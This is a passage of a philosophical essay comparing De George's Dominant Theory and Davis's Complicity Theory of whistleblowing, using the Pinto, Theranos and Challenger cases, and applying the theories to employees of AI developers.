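# The Dominant and Complicity Theories of Whistleblowing, and Their Use for Employees of AI Developers

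## What whistleblowing is and why it needs a justification

Whistleblowing occurs when a present or former insider goes outside authorised channels to disclose harm or wrongdoing by an organisation, with the aim of stopping or exposing it. Philosophers have argued since the early 1980s about when an employee may do this and when an employee must. Much of that argument concerns two theories. The Dominant Theory, which descends from the work of Richard De George, bases the case for disclosure on preventing harm to the public. The Complicity Theory, which Michael Davis put forward in the 1990s, bases it on the employee's own part in the wrong. Neither philosopher had artificial intelligence in mind, but staff at the companies that train the most capable AI models can now face the same question of what to do when they learn that their employer may be doing something dangerous.

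In 2015 Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, discovered that the firm was deceiving regulators and investors about how well its products worked, and told a state regulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry uses his case to pick out five elements that most definitions of whistleblowing share. A whistleblower is an insider who reveals non-public information about illegal or immoral activity, goes outside the usual chain of command to do so, and wants to solve the problem.

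Scholars disagree about borderline cases. Peter Jubb's definition, which the philosopher Candice Delmas sets out in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), requires an outside recipient who could remedy the wrong and requires that the information enter the public domain. The public-domain condition seems too strict, because taken literally it would exclude a confidential tip to a regulator who then fixed the problem quietly. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* reproduces John Boatright's definition, which is usefully looser. The conduct need not be illegal, only "opposed in some significant way to the public interest".

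### Acts that resemble whistleblowing

Suppose a chemist at a water-testing firm finds out that managers have been deleting readings that show too much lead. Telling the state water regulator would be whistleblowing. The chemist has other options, but each lacks some feature of whistleblowing.

Taking the readings to the laboratory director would be an internal report, because it stays within authorised channels. Sources differ on whether such reports are whistleblowing. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, includes reports within the organisation, to supervisory authorities and to the public through the media, but adds that public reports raise the most ethical questions. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* summary defines it by whether the employee was authorised to contact the recipient, so going over a manager's head could count even if the information stayed within the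 organisation. Since most of the moral difficulty begins when information leaves the organisation, it is clearer to use "internal report" for a concern raised with a manager, a company channel or the board, and "external disclosure" for information that an employee gives to a regulator, legislator, journalist or the public without the company's authorisation.

By selling the readings to a competitor, the chemist would be disclosing confidential information, but not to stop or expose the wrong. Delmas, following Jubb, similarly distinguishes whistleblowers from informers, who trade an accusation for a personal benefit such as a shorter prison sentence. A reward does not rule out whistleblowing, however, because people can want a reward and also want the wrong to stop. Delmas counts Bradley Birkenfeld as a whistleblower, even though the United States government paid him $104 million for disclosing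 fraud at a Swiss bank.

The chemist might instead resign in disgust and keep quiet about the reason, which would be protest without disclosure. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is close to the boundary between the two. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that he announced his departure and growing concerns on the forum LessWrong, and revealed that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. Leaving and voicing concern was protest, but telling outsiders what the company asked of departing staff was at least arguably disclosure.

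Or the chemist might write a newspaper column arguing, from published figures, that the legal limits on lead are too loose. This is ordinary public criticism because it reveals no non-public information about the firm. Insiders can criticize in this way too. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. The letter is also public criticism, since it described a general problem and revealed no particular hidden danger.

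Delmas goes further than most in counting outsiders, such as investigative journalists, as whistleblowers. The more common view, found in Bok's *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980), is that whistleblowers sound the alarm "from within the very organization in which they work". There is a good reason to prefer this view. Delmas herself points out that the journalists who published Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had no duty of confidentiality to break, while Snowden did. An outsider who exposes a company may need courage and accuracy, but does not have to justify breaking a promise.

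### Why disclosure needs a justification

Many philosophers hold that whistleblowing is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it and the whistleblower needs a weightier reason in its favor. They point to loyalty, to promises of confidentiality, and to the harm that disclosure does to the firm and the people in it. On this view, whistleblowing needs a justification even though telling the truth about a wrong is normally good, and even though one might expect the people hiding the wrong to be the ones who must justify themselves.

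Employees often promise to keep their employer's secrets, and a freely made promise gives them a reason to do so. The strength of that reason depends partly on what they promised. In an example Delmas takes from the television series *The Sopranos*, a gangster swears to his boss that he will keep quiet about a murder, but he is not morally bound to do so. A defender of secrecy can answer that some duties forbid the people who hold them to weigh reasons at all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls such duties exclusionary, and his standard example is the duty to obey the law. Delmas responds with an argument from Kimberley Brownlee. Formal rules for a job have to be general, so they will sometimes clash with the moral responsibilities that give the job its point, and Brownlee thinks the responsibilities should take priority in those cases. Delmas admits that she has only sketched this defence.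 But she is writing about state secrets, which are protected by laws with democratic authority. If even the duty to obey those laws can give way, a private company's confidentiality agreement can hardly be absolute.

Not every confidential fact deserves the same protection. William Saunders is a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he separates trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from the much larger body of non-public information, which includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Breaking a promise to keep trade secrets can put a company out of business. It is harder to see what legitimate interest a company has in keeping the other information confidential when it concerns a danger to the public.

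The harm to the firm is easier to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on loyalty notes that an organisation may lose control of its affairs to outside investigators, that the costs may cripple it, and that many of those who suffer may be little more than innocent bystanders. If the water-testing firm closes, its receptionist loses a job along with the managers who deleted the readings. If the chemist has misread the data, this harm has no benefit.

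Loyalty has caused the most dispute. The traditional view is that employees owe their organisation some allegiance, which includes settling grievances inside it. In experiments by Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015), people led to endorse fairness said they were more willing to blow the whistle than people led to endorse loyalty. When participants wrote about real misconduct they had witnessed, those who had reported it mainly cited fairness, while those who had stayed silent mainly cited loyalty. Some of those who stayed silent may have cited loyalty when their real reason was fear. The findings concern people's motives and leave open whether employees owe their employer any loyalty.

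Ronald Duska denies that employees owe their employers loyalty. He argues that loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, whereas employment is an exchange of labour for money. If he is right, the supposed moral conflict over loyalty disappears. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his argument, the only remaining conflict is between what whistleblowers owe society and what they owe themselves, given the reprisals they can expect.

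John Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, answers that the phrase "self-sacrifice without expectation of reward" makes Duska's claim about loyalty false if read narrowly and his claim about employment false if read broadly. Suppose the phrase means giving up something large for nothing, as parents do. Then loyalty is surely possible in less demanding relationships, such as membership of a club. If it instead covers any unrewarded effort for others, employees make such sacrifices whenever they stay late to help a team finish. This dilemma seems to me a reason to reject Duska's argument, but not a reason to believe that employees owe loyalty, because anyone who asserts that duty still has to explain where it comes from.

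Corvino agrees with Duska that loyalty and the duty to blow the whistle do not conflict. Robert Larmer had already argued in 1992 that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer. More cautious writers accept that the two can conflict and ask what happens to the loyalty when they do. The firm may have forfeited its claim to loyalty by acting badly, in which case the whistleblower betrays nobody. Or the firm may keep that claim but public safety overrides it, in which case the whistleblower acts rightly but may have something to apologise for, at least to blameless colleagues.

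Whistleblowing needs a justification whatever the outcome of this debate. Even if employees owe no loyalty, the broken promise and the harm to bystanders remain, though the whistleblower has less to outweigh. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) distinguishes views that treat disclosure as an individual's extraordinary last resort from views that treat it as an ordinary duty, part of how members of an organisation answer for what it does and correct it. On the second approach, silence needs explaining at least as much as disclosure does.

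### Permission, duty and conditions

An act is *permissible* if it is neither wrong to do nor wrong to leave undone, such as going home early from a party. It is *obligatory* if leaving it undone would be wrong, such as repaying a friend's loan on the agreed day. It is *supererogatory* if it is good but beyond what duty requires, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Boot raises the possibility that whistleblowing is supererogatory, because whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison. Shultz and his family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars dealing with Theranos's lawyers. It is hard to defend the view that anyone who sees a wrong is obliged to accept such harms, or the view that people are never obliged to make sacrifices.

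Both theories list conditions, and the effect of failing one depends on whether the conditions are sufficient or necessary. A *sufficient* condition guarantees the result. Heavy rain on an uncovered lawn is sufficient for wet grass, though a sprinkler would also wet it. A *necessary* condition is one without which the result cannot occur. A petrol car needs fuel to run, but fuel alone will not start it if the battery is flat. If a set of conditions is only sufficient for a duty to disclose, an employee who fails to meet one of them may still have that duty on some other ground. If each condition is necessary, an employee who fails to meet any one of them has no duty to disclose.

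### Where the two theories come from

In a 1981 article, "Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations", De George asked what morality required of the engineers who worked on the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), which reviews the dispute that followed, argues that engineers' responsibilities here are no different from those of any other employee in a relevantly similar position. This matters because a theory tied to engineers' professional code would barely apply to a policy analyst or a machine-learning researcher.

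Davis replied in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He restated the view he was attacking, which he called the "standard theory", with three conditions for whistleblowing to be permissible and two more for it to be a duty. He then proposed his own "complicity theory", with six conditions for a duty to disclose. In *Repercussions and responsibility*, Madeleine Kenyon calls the two views the "Dominant Theory" and the "Complicity Theory", citing Davis's entry on whistleblowing in the 2012 edition of the *Encyclopedia of Applied Ethics* for both names. Other writers call the standard theory the "received view".

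### What staff of AI developers can see

An AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, knows a good deal about its systems that outsiders cannot check. Test results are one example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, which promises to publish information about a model's capabilities, evaluations and risk classification while taking care to protect commercially sensitive material. The public therefore gets an edited version of what employees can read in full. Staff also work with models before the public knows much about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of its development. The paper calls for developers to disclose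 how long such models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It also points out that California law, which already requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, does not specify what information about these deployments companies must disclose. Incidents and weak safeguards are even harder to see from outside. David Rein of the evaluation group METR found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, but only after three weeks of testing with the company's cooperation. Employees may also see their company depart from its safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anyone can read those rules, but usually only someone on the staff would know that a team had skipped a promised test to meet a launch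 date.

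## The Dominant Theory: three conditions for permission, two more for a duty

De George offered his conditions in 1981 as "a rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations who were thinking of going public about an unsafe product. Davis later restated them more generally. *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from a TU Delft engineering ethics course, reproduces what appears to be Davis's version but attributes it to De George. The five conditions are as follows.

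- **D1.** The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public, which includes users of the product and innocent bystanders.
- **D2.** The employee has identified the threat, reported it to an immediate superior, made clear both the danger and the objection to it, and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
- **D3.** The employee has exhausted the other internal procedures, or has used as many of them as is reasonable given the danger to other people and to the employee.
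- **D4.** The employee has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the threat is real.
- **D5.** The employee has good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost, all things considered.

D1 to D3 together make external disclosure permissible, and all five conditions together make it obligatory. In the earlier example, a chemist's managers have been deleting lead readings, and the lead will harm people who drink the water (D1). The chemist has told the laboratory director (D2), then the compliance office and the board (D3), and none of them acted. The chemist may now tell the state regulator. To have a duty to tell it, the chemist would also need evidence, such as copies of the deleted readings (D4), and good reason to think that the regulator would act and that the burden of telling it would be reasonable (D5).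 A chemist who saw the readings only once, on a colleague's screen, and cannot get hold of them may speak up but has no duty to, so speaking up would be supererogatory.

### How the wording changed

The 1981 text, which Lee (2006) quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, covers only "information about the safety of a product", so it gives no guidance to an employee who discovers a fraud. De George's textbook later widened D1 to harm from a firm's product or policy. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, reproduces a version that counts harm to employees as well as to the public, and applies it to financial planners at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia who knowingly gave elderly customers harmful advice. The customers suffered severe losses, though nobody would naturally call the advice a product safety problem.

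The requirement to report internally became looser. In 1981 the employee had to exhaust the channels available in the corporation, including the board. In the version Novakovic reproduces, the employee goes to the board only if necessary and possible. Davis's restatement goes further and lets employees skip steps that would endanger them or others.

D4 also became easier to satisfy. The 1981 version requires documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer that the engineer's view of the situation is correct and that "the company policy is wrong". Davis's restatement drops the requirement for documents and the clause about policy, so the evidence only has to establish the threat.

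D5 changed most. In 1981 De George required "strong evidence" that going public "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm", but he did not mention the harm that disclosure might do to the employee. Read literally, the 1981 version means that an engineer who was sure of success would have a duty to go public even if it meant losing a career and a house. The later versions include the risk to the employee. *A New Whistleblower Ethic (Part 1)* (2016), a blog post by a whistleblower at the nonprofit HomeFirst, paraphrases the 2006 edition of De George's textbook as requiring good reason to believe that going public will bring the necessary changes and "will be worth the risk of retaliation". Mintz (2024), in *When Should You Blow the Whistle?*, uses the phrase "worth the risk to oneself". Davis's phrase, "at reasonable cost (all things considered)", is broader because it could also include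 harm to blameless colleagues.

Lowering D5's standard of proof gives more employees a duty to disclose, because it is much easier to have good reason to expect success than to have strong evidence of it. However, taking the downsides of disclosure into account reduces the number who have that duty.

Bouville overlooks this change in *Whistle-blowing and morality* (2007), which criticizes De George's 2005 account for making the difference between optional and mandatory whistleblowing independent of the employee. This is a fair criticism of the 1981 wording, but it is hard to reconcile with the paraphrase of the 2006 edition or with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports that by 2009 De George considered both the disclosure's likely success and its effects on the whistleblower.

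### The principle beneath the conditions

The theory rests on a duty to prevent serious harm to others when one can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. For example, a passer-by who can save a drowning swimmer by throwing a rope ought to throw it, but need not attempt a rescue if the only way to help is to swim through a current that has already drowned two people.

Unlike throwing a rope, whistleblowing can wrong or hurt the firm and the people in it. *A New Whistleblower Ethic* cites Hoffman and Schwartz's commentary on De George, *The Morality of Whistleblowing* (2015), for this concern. D2 and D3 address it by giving the firm a chance to fix the problem before anyone outside hears of it. D4 makes it less likely that an employee will feel bound to accuse a firm that has done nothing dangerous. The harm in D1 has to be serious because, according to the Stanford entry, the duty to prevent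 harm outweighs loyalty only when the harm is great enough.

Writers disagree about how much the rescuer has to give up. Mintz describes the standard theory as a duty to prevent serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, but later adds that no one has to take actions that might harm their own interests. Taken literally, this would eliminate almost every duty to disclose, since nearly any disclosure might harm the employee. Davis's "reasonable cost" seems better, because the sacrifice it requires can increase with the seriousness of the harm. An employee might have to put up with an unpleasant year at work to prevent several deaths, but would not have to go bankrupt to prevent minor injuries.

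Bouville doubts that anyone has a duty to save lives at great personal sacrifice. He invites readers to sell their house, their cars and everything else they own and send the money to people who are starving. He argues that this would save more lives than any whistleblower has, yet nobody does it, so people who demand such sacrifices of others are setting a rule they do not follow themselves. How people behave is weak evidence of what they owe, since they may be failing in their duty. But the argument does expose a weakness in the 1981 version of D5. It has little force against the later versions, because losing everything is not a reasonable cost and so D5 would not be met.

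The principle explains the duty better than the permission. According to Oxford University Press, the "harm-preventing view" justifies whistleblowers who start a causal process that prevents serious harm. D1 to D3 do not require disclosure to start such a process. An employee could meet all three while knowing that nobody outside would listen, and it is unclear why preventing harm would then justify breaking a promise. A defender could make a small change to the theory and permit disclosure only when it has some real chance of helping. The conditions for a duty would still be much stricter than those for permission.

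### Sufficient conditions, or necessary ones as well?

Davis presents the standard theory as giving sufficient, but not necessary, conditions for justified whistleblowing. On that reading, an employee who skipped D2 might still be justified, perhaps because there was no time to find a manager before the harm occurred.

De George's wording is less consistent. In 1981 he wrote that employees may go public "if the following conditions are met", which makes D1 to D3 sufficient for permission, but that for an engineer to have an obligation, the two further conditions "have to be fulfilled", which makes D4 and D5 necessary for the duty. The later wording that Novakovic reproduces falls between a sufficient and a necessary condition. In that version, an employee who has not reported to a supervisor is "not clearly justifiable" in blowing the whistle, which implies that such an employee might still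 be justified.

Many objections to the theory depend on whether its conditions are read as necessary or as sufficient. An employee with good reason to bypass a corrupt manager is a counterexample to the claim that D2 is necessary, but not to the claim that D1 to D3 are sufficient. If defenders always fall back on sufficiency, however, the theory can't guide most employees who are unsure what to do, because people consult a list like this to find out whether they may act when a condition is unmet.

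The phrase "rule of thumb" suggests a sensible middle position. Meeting the conditions is enough to establish permission (or a duty) to disclose, and failing one creates a presumption against it that a good enough reason can overcome. For example, a chemist who bypassed the laboratory director could justify doing so if the director was the one deleting the readings, but not merely by disliking the director.

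### The Ford Pinto

De George developed the conditions while thinking about the engineers who worked on the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle. Much of what people at Ford knew about the danger came out in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California lawsuit over a 1972 crash that killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger. In Ford's tests of prototypes, a rear impact at 21 miles an hour had punctured the tank. Fairly cheap changes would have made the car safer. Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer and executive, testified that top management knew about the danger and the remedies when it went ahead with production.

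In August 1978 another Pinto caught fire after a rear-end collision on an Indiana highway, and three teenagers died. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. They had to prove that Ford consciously disregarded the harm it might cause and departed substantially from acceptable standards of conduct, and in 1980 the jury acquitted the company.

De George thought that discussions of engineering ethics were replacing the myth that ethics has no place in engineering with the myth that engineers should be moral heroes. He accepted that no manufacturer should fall below the standard set by the state of the art in engineering. But he held that engineers in large corporations do not usually set policy or decide how much risk is acceptable.

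With hindsight, D1 looks easy to meet, because people died in these fires. The risk in any one Pinto was small, but D1 concerns the total harm to the public, and across so many cars some deaths were close to certain. However, every small car of the period carried some risk of fire, and D1 does not specify how much more dangerous than its rivals a car must be before the harm counts as serious and considerable.

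An engineer who had only handed in the crash-test results would have failed D2, because Davis's restatement requires the employee to explain the objection as well as the danger, and a test report may contain no objection. D3 would have required the engineer to take the objection further up the hierarchy, as far as the board if necessary. Copp's testimony that top management already knew about the danger suggests that an engineer who tried this would have had little success, but it does not show that any engineer had done it.

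Whether the engineers could have met D4 depends on the version. Crash-test records are good evidence that a tank could rupture in a fairly slow collision, and Davis's version requires little more than that. The 1981 version also requires evidence that the company's policy was wrong. An engineer would have had to argue that the risk was unacceptable for a cheap small car, which is the kind of judgment De George thought engineers did not usually make. Impartial observers disagreed about it too. The Indiana jury acquitted Ford, while the jury in *Grimshaw* awarded punitive damages. The two juries applied different standards of proof to different charges, but their verdicts show how uncertain an engineer might reasonably have been.

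D5 is the hardest condition to apply to the engineers. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published an exposé of the Pinto, and in June 1978, under pressure from federal regulators, Ford announced a recall of about 1.5 million cars. Publicity seems to have helped, but not in time to prevent the Indiana crash two months after the announcement. An engineer deciding in 1970, before there were any deaths to report, could hardly have had strong evidence that going public would work.

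The theory therefore permits a Pinto engineer who had objected all the way to the board to go public, but probably does not require it, at least on the 1981 wording. Some readers will find this too lenient, but a more serious worry is that employees can control whether they meet D2 and D3. If these conditions are necessary for a duty to go public, an engineer who never complains never acquires that duty, and so seems to escape responsibility by doing nothing. De George's defenders can reply that the conditions cover only going public. An engineer who knows of a serious danger already has a duty to report it inside the company, because doing so usually takes little sacrifice and may prevent the harm. The silent engineer has failed in that duty and cannot use the failure as an excuse.

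Holding the engineers to a modest standard also shifts attention to the people who designed their organisation. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) cites De George's article in support of creating structures that encourage ethical behaviour, instead of expecting individuals to be heroes. It also describes the opposing view that individual accountability needs more emphasis because large organisations spread responsibility so thinly. Both views could be right about the Pinto, since Ford could have given its engineers a better way to object, and they could have objected more forcefully even without one.

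### Harm that turns out not to exist

D1 depends on whether the organisation will actually do harm, not on whether the employee expects it to. Suppose an engineer has excellent test data indicating that a brake will fail, cannot persuade managers or the board to act, and tells a regulator. A faulty sensor turns out to have corrupted the data, and the brake is safe. The engineer did everything one could ask, but D1 was never satisfied. If D1 is necessary, the engineer had no permission to speak. A colleague who distrusts a different part on a hunch, and happens to be right, does satisfy D1.

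One reply is that the engineer's disclosure was wrong, because it damaged a company that was endangering nobody, but that the engineer was not to blame. Bouville notes that we pity an employee who loses a job for blowing the whistle on a product that proves safe, and he infers that the employee must have done something right, since otherwise we would blame them. That doesn't follow, because we also pity people who do the wrong thing through no fault of their own, such as a driver who hits a child who has run out from behind a parked van.

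Even so, this reply does not help anyone decide what to do. The engineer has to judge whether speaking is permissible before doing so, using only the evidence available then. Oxford University Press's definition of whistleblowing refers to wrongdoing that the employee "justifiably believes" to be serious. D1 would be more useful with similar wording. It would then permit some disclosures that hurt innocent firms, which is a drawback, but no rule that people can follow will prevent every honest mistake.

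Critics also object that D1 covers too little. Gene James (1980), in *Whistleblowing: Its Nature and Justification*, counts both illegal and socially harmful activities among what whistleblowers expose. Some illegal conduct does no identifiable serious harm, and D1 gives no permission to reveal it. Davis later made a related problem one of his three paradoxes. *A New Whistleblower Ethic* adds that companies can always claim a particular wrong was minor, even when it belongs to a damaging pattern. Its examples include banks that blamed careless credit checks on a few individuals or offices, although such practices together contributed to the 2007 financial crisis.

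Later versions of D1 partly answer this objection by referring to a firm's *policy*, since a policy of many small wrongs can do considerable harm in total. In practice, though, a clerk who sees a dozen improperly signed mortgage documents may have no way to discover that thousands of others exist.

### Reporting inside the organisation first

Employees have good reasons to report a problem internally first. A manager may be able to fix it in a day, or may know something that shows there is no problem. The employee also avoids breaking a promise of confidentiality unnecessarily. *A New Whistleblower Ethic* lists Florida, Indiana, Louisiana, New Hampshire and New York among the American states whose laws similarly expect employees to give their superiors a chance to correct the problem.

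But internal reporting can take a long time. Jeff Morris, the whistleblower in Novakovic's article, spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank and the Australian financial regulator to confront what the planners were doing before going to the media in 2013. The regulator caused part of that delay, so it was not all due to D2 and D3, but any customers who received bad advice in the meantime were still harmed.

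Internal reporting also reveals who the reporter is. As *A New Whistleblower Ethic* points out, an employee who calls something wrong, not merely inefficient, shows managers that they may not be able to count on that employee's silence in future. Retaliation can then take forms that are hard to prove. Kenyon, writing in a student journal, argues that internal reporting is safer for people with long service, senior positions and credibility, who also tend to have more social privilege.

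Sometimes the superior is involved in the wrongdoing. The EBSCO entry on whistleblowing gives the example of Mark Felt, the associate director of the FBI who gave *Washington Post* reporters details of illegal activity by members of the Nixon administration. Reporting to his immediate superior, acting director L. Patrick Gray, would have warned the people under investigation, because Gray shared FBI files on the investigation with the White House. Gray later admitted destroying documents.

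Davis's restatement deals with some of these cases, because it requires only as many internal steps as the danger to others and to the employee makes reasonable. But this exception is in D3, not D2. An employee may skip the board if going there is dangerous, but must still begin with the immediate superior, who is often the person best placed to retaliate or hide evidence. Applying the exception to both conditions would make more sense. Employees would then have to report internally unless they had good reason to think that doing so would endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence, or take too long to prevent the harm.

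### Speaking without proof

De George required evidence (condition D4) for a duty to blow the whistle but not for permission. Some later writers omit this distinction. Novakovic presents the first four conditions as conditions for permissible whistleblowing, and Mintz does the same with all five. They may have doubted that an employee could be free to damage a company's reputation without evidence to show an impartial observer.

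The worry is reasonable, but moving D4 would create a worse problem. Companies control their own documents, so if employees could speak only with documentary proof, a firm could make disclosure impermissible by restricting access to its files. An employee who had seen a falsified safety report but could not copy it would have to keep quiet, even though a regulator could demand the original within a week.

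The conditions for permission already require the employee to have some basis for believing in the danger. In Davis's version of D2, the employee has *identified* the threat, and a lucky guess doesn't count as identifying it. The employee must also have explained the danger to superiors, which gave them a chance to show that it wasn't real. It would help to state this requirement openly. Permission could depend on the employee having good grounds for the belief, while the duty would still depend on evidence that could convince someone else.

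The duty reasonably requires more than the permission, because disclosure often harms the person who makes it and is unlikely to succeed if nobody believes them. *A New Whistleblower Ethic* warns that even when employees have evidence, it is seldom as clear as it first seems to them, because the company can contest it, offer a different interpretation or try to exclude it as confidential.

### Predicting what disclosure will achieve

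Few employees can know what will happen after they speak. *A New Whistleblower Ethic* describes ten issues that its author raised at HomeFirst. After more than two years, only two had changed the organisation's behaviour, and only in minor ways. Morris's disclosures, by contrast, led to the dismissal of planners and helped to bring about a royal commission into Australian financial services. Felt's contributed to the resignation of a president. Probably none of the three could have predicted these results with much confidence.

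On the 1981 wording, then, hardly anyone would have a duty to disclose. Davis's version is easier to satisfy because the employee needs only good reason to think that disclosure will *probably* prevent the harm. But "probably" gives odd results when the stakes differ. Suppose one employee has a 60% chance of preventing a single broken arm, and another has a 20% chance of preventing 100 deaths. Only the first will probably succeed, so only the first meets D5, even though the second would save 20 lives on average. It would be better to weigh the chance of success and the size of the harm prevented together against the harm that disclosure would do. The textbook's requirement that disclosure be worth the risk is closer to this than Davis's wording.

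Whistleblowers can suffer severe harm. Bouville cites interviews by Rothschild and Miethe (1999), in which about two thirds of whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire, about the same share had severe financial problems, and 84% had severe depression or anxiety. These figures may overstate the typical risk, because whistleblowers who had an easier time may be less likely to appear in such a study. But even if the true rates were half as high, many employees could reasonably conclude that D5 did not hold for them.

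A company that punishes whistleblowers harshly can make disclosure so harmful to its employees that they no longer have a duty to disclose. This is uncomfortable, because the worst employers would then have the staff with the fewest obligations to expose them. But the same is true of any duty to rescue. If a gunman threatens to shoot anyone who helps an injured person, bystanders may no longer have a duty to help, and the gunman is to blame for what follows. The result is also a good argument for legal protection, which reduces the harm that whistleblowers risk. That protection strengthens the duty only if it works in practice, and *A New Whistleblower Ethic* reports that it rarely does.

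Weighing the risk to the employee also helps answer another of Bouville's complaints. He argues that it is inconsistent to call whistleblowing mandatory and whistleblowers heroes, because a hero goes beyond what duty requires. The Dominant Theory allows both descriptions, but for different people. An employee with solid evidence, a responsive regulator and a secure job has a duty to speak and deserves no special praise for doing so. Morris was fired, lost his family under the financial strain and was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. If he could foresee this, D5 did not hold for him, and he did more than the theory required.

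## Davis's three paradoxes and the replies to them

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis argues that the Dominant Theory is inconsistent with what we know, or think we know, about real whistleblowers. He accepts that most moral rules have some exceptions, but objects that this theory faces "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule". The paradox of burden is about how much whistleblowers suffer, the paradox of missing harm is about the kinds of wrong they reveal, and the paradox of failure is about how little they achieve.

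Kline's *On complicity theory* (2006) defends the Dominant Theory, which he identifies with Norman Bowie as well as De George. He argues that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the theory or on misreadings of its model cases, such as the Ford Pinto and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If Davis misunderstood the theory, his conclusions would not follow even if his facts were correct, whereas misreading the cases would put the facts themselves in doubt.

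The paradoxes of burden and failure both concern D5, which affects only whether an employee has a duty to disclose. Even if both succeed, the theory can still permit the disclosures in question and praise the people who made them. The paradox of missing harm concerns D1, so it also calls into question whether the theory permits disclosure.

### The paradox of burden

1. Employees have a duty to disclose only if they can do so at reasonable cost.
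2. Disclosure usually costs whistleblowers more than that.
3. So most whistleblowers had no duty to disclose.
4. But many whistleblowers say they felt they had a duty, and many of them were right.
5. So the theory is wrong about many whistleblowers.

Much evidence shows that speaking up can be ruinous. Most of the whistleblowers Rothschild and Miethe interviewed had lost their jobs or had to retire. In *Filling in the Gap*, Ali (2026) describes an employee in Georgia named Coward. After a suicide attempt, her managers asked staff for statements. Coward told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible, and her employer fired her. Her claim under Georgia's whistleblower statute failed before trial. Ali calls her experience commonplace.

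Having an important job, or one that involves enforcing the rules, may not protect a whistleblower from retaliation. Allan McDonald ran the solid-rocket-motor project at Morton Thiokol, which built Challenger's booster rockets, until he testified to the presidential commission on the disaster. The company then gave him a new post with a shared staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers* (1986), Thiokol called this a reorganization, but the commission's chairman concluded that it was punishment. Kate Kenny's *Whistleblowing* (2019) describes financial firms that ostracized conscientious employees even when their job was to ensure compliance with regulations. The harm can also outlast the job. Lewis and Garrick warn in *How can reporters and others affected by the whistleblowing process be compensated* that whistleblowers may suffer serious psychiatric harm, and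 consider when British law might award damages for it.

It is much harder to tell how often this happens. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who also testified, wrote in an account hosted by the Online Ethics Center that research shows organisations punish *all* whistleblowers who report externally. That can't be right, and the way researchers find whistleblowers helps explain the bleak picture. Support groups mostly hear from people who have already suffered reprisals, and seldom from people whose concerns were dealt with promptly.

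Suppose 1,000 employees disclose wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer badly. Researchers find half of those 200, because many have gone to lawyers, support groups or newspapers, but only one in 20 of the other 800. They interview 100 people who suffered badly and 40 who did not, so they would report that 71% of whistleblowers suffer badly, when the true figure is 20%. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because employees who expected the worst may have kept quiet. Those who spoke would then have had less to fear than their silent colleagues.

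So Davis's premise that disclosure *usually* places too great a burden on the whistleblower is less secure than the interviews suggest. But D5 depends on what an employee can foresee, and a substantial risk of dismissal or depression can be an unreasonable burden even if most whistleblowers avoid both. The legal research site LLRX calls the aftermath "predictable and devastating" for people who blow the whistle while still employed. If it is predictable, these employees should consider it when deciding whether to speak.

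A defender can also question which harms to the employee should count. D2 and D3 require employees to report internally first, and much of the retaliation may come at that stage. Coward, for example, lost her job for answering her own managers' questions. A company that has already fired someone for complaining to the board has fewer ways left to hurt them if they then call a regulator. The added harm from the call might be reasonable to accept even though the total harm is not. Some badly treated employees would then have a duty after all, but probably not most, because a former employee can still face a lawsuit or struggle to find another job in the industry.

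The premise that many whistleblowers were right about their duty is easier to deny, because feeling bound to act is weak evidence of a duty. People who do heroic things often say they had no choice. Someone who runs into a burning house to save a neighbour's child may insist that anyone would have done the same, but we would not blame another neighbour who stayed outside.

A more informative test is whether we would blame a colleague who knew the same facts and kept quiet. If a payroll clerk at the water-testing firm came across the deleted lead readings, but speaking up would mean losing the salary that supports a sick child, most people would not blame the clerk for staying silent. Many people would blame the chemist who signed the false reports for staying silent, even if the chemist had the same evidence and would suffer the same loss. D5 can't explain this difference, because the chance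 of success and the loss are identical. A plausible explanation is that people have to accept larger losses to undo harm they helped to cause than to prevent harm that others are causing. For example, I don't have to spend my savings repairing a stranger's roof, but I may have to if I dropped a tree on it.

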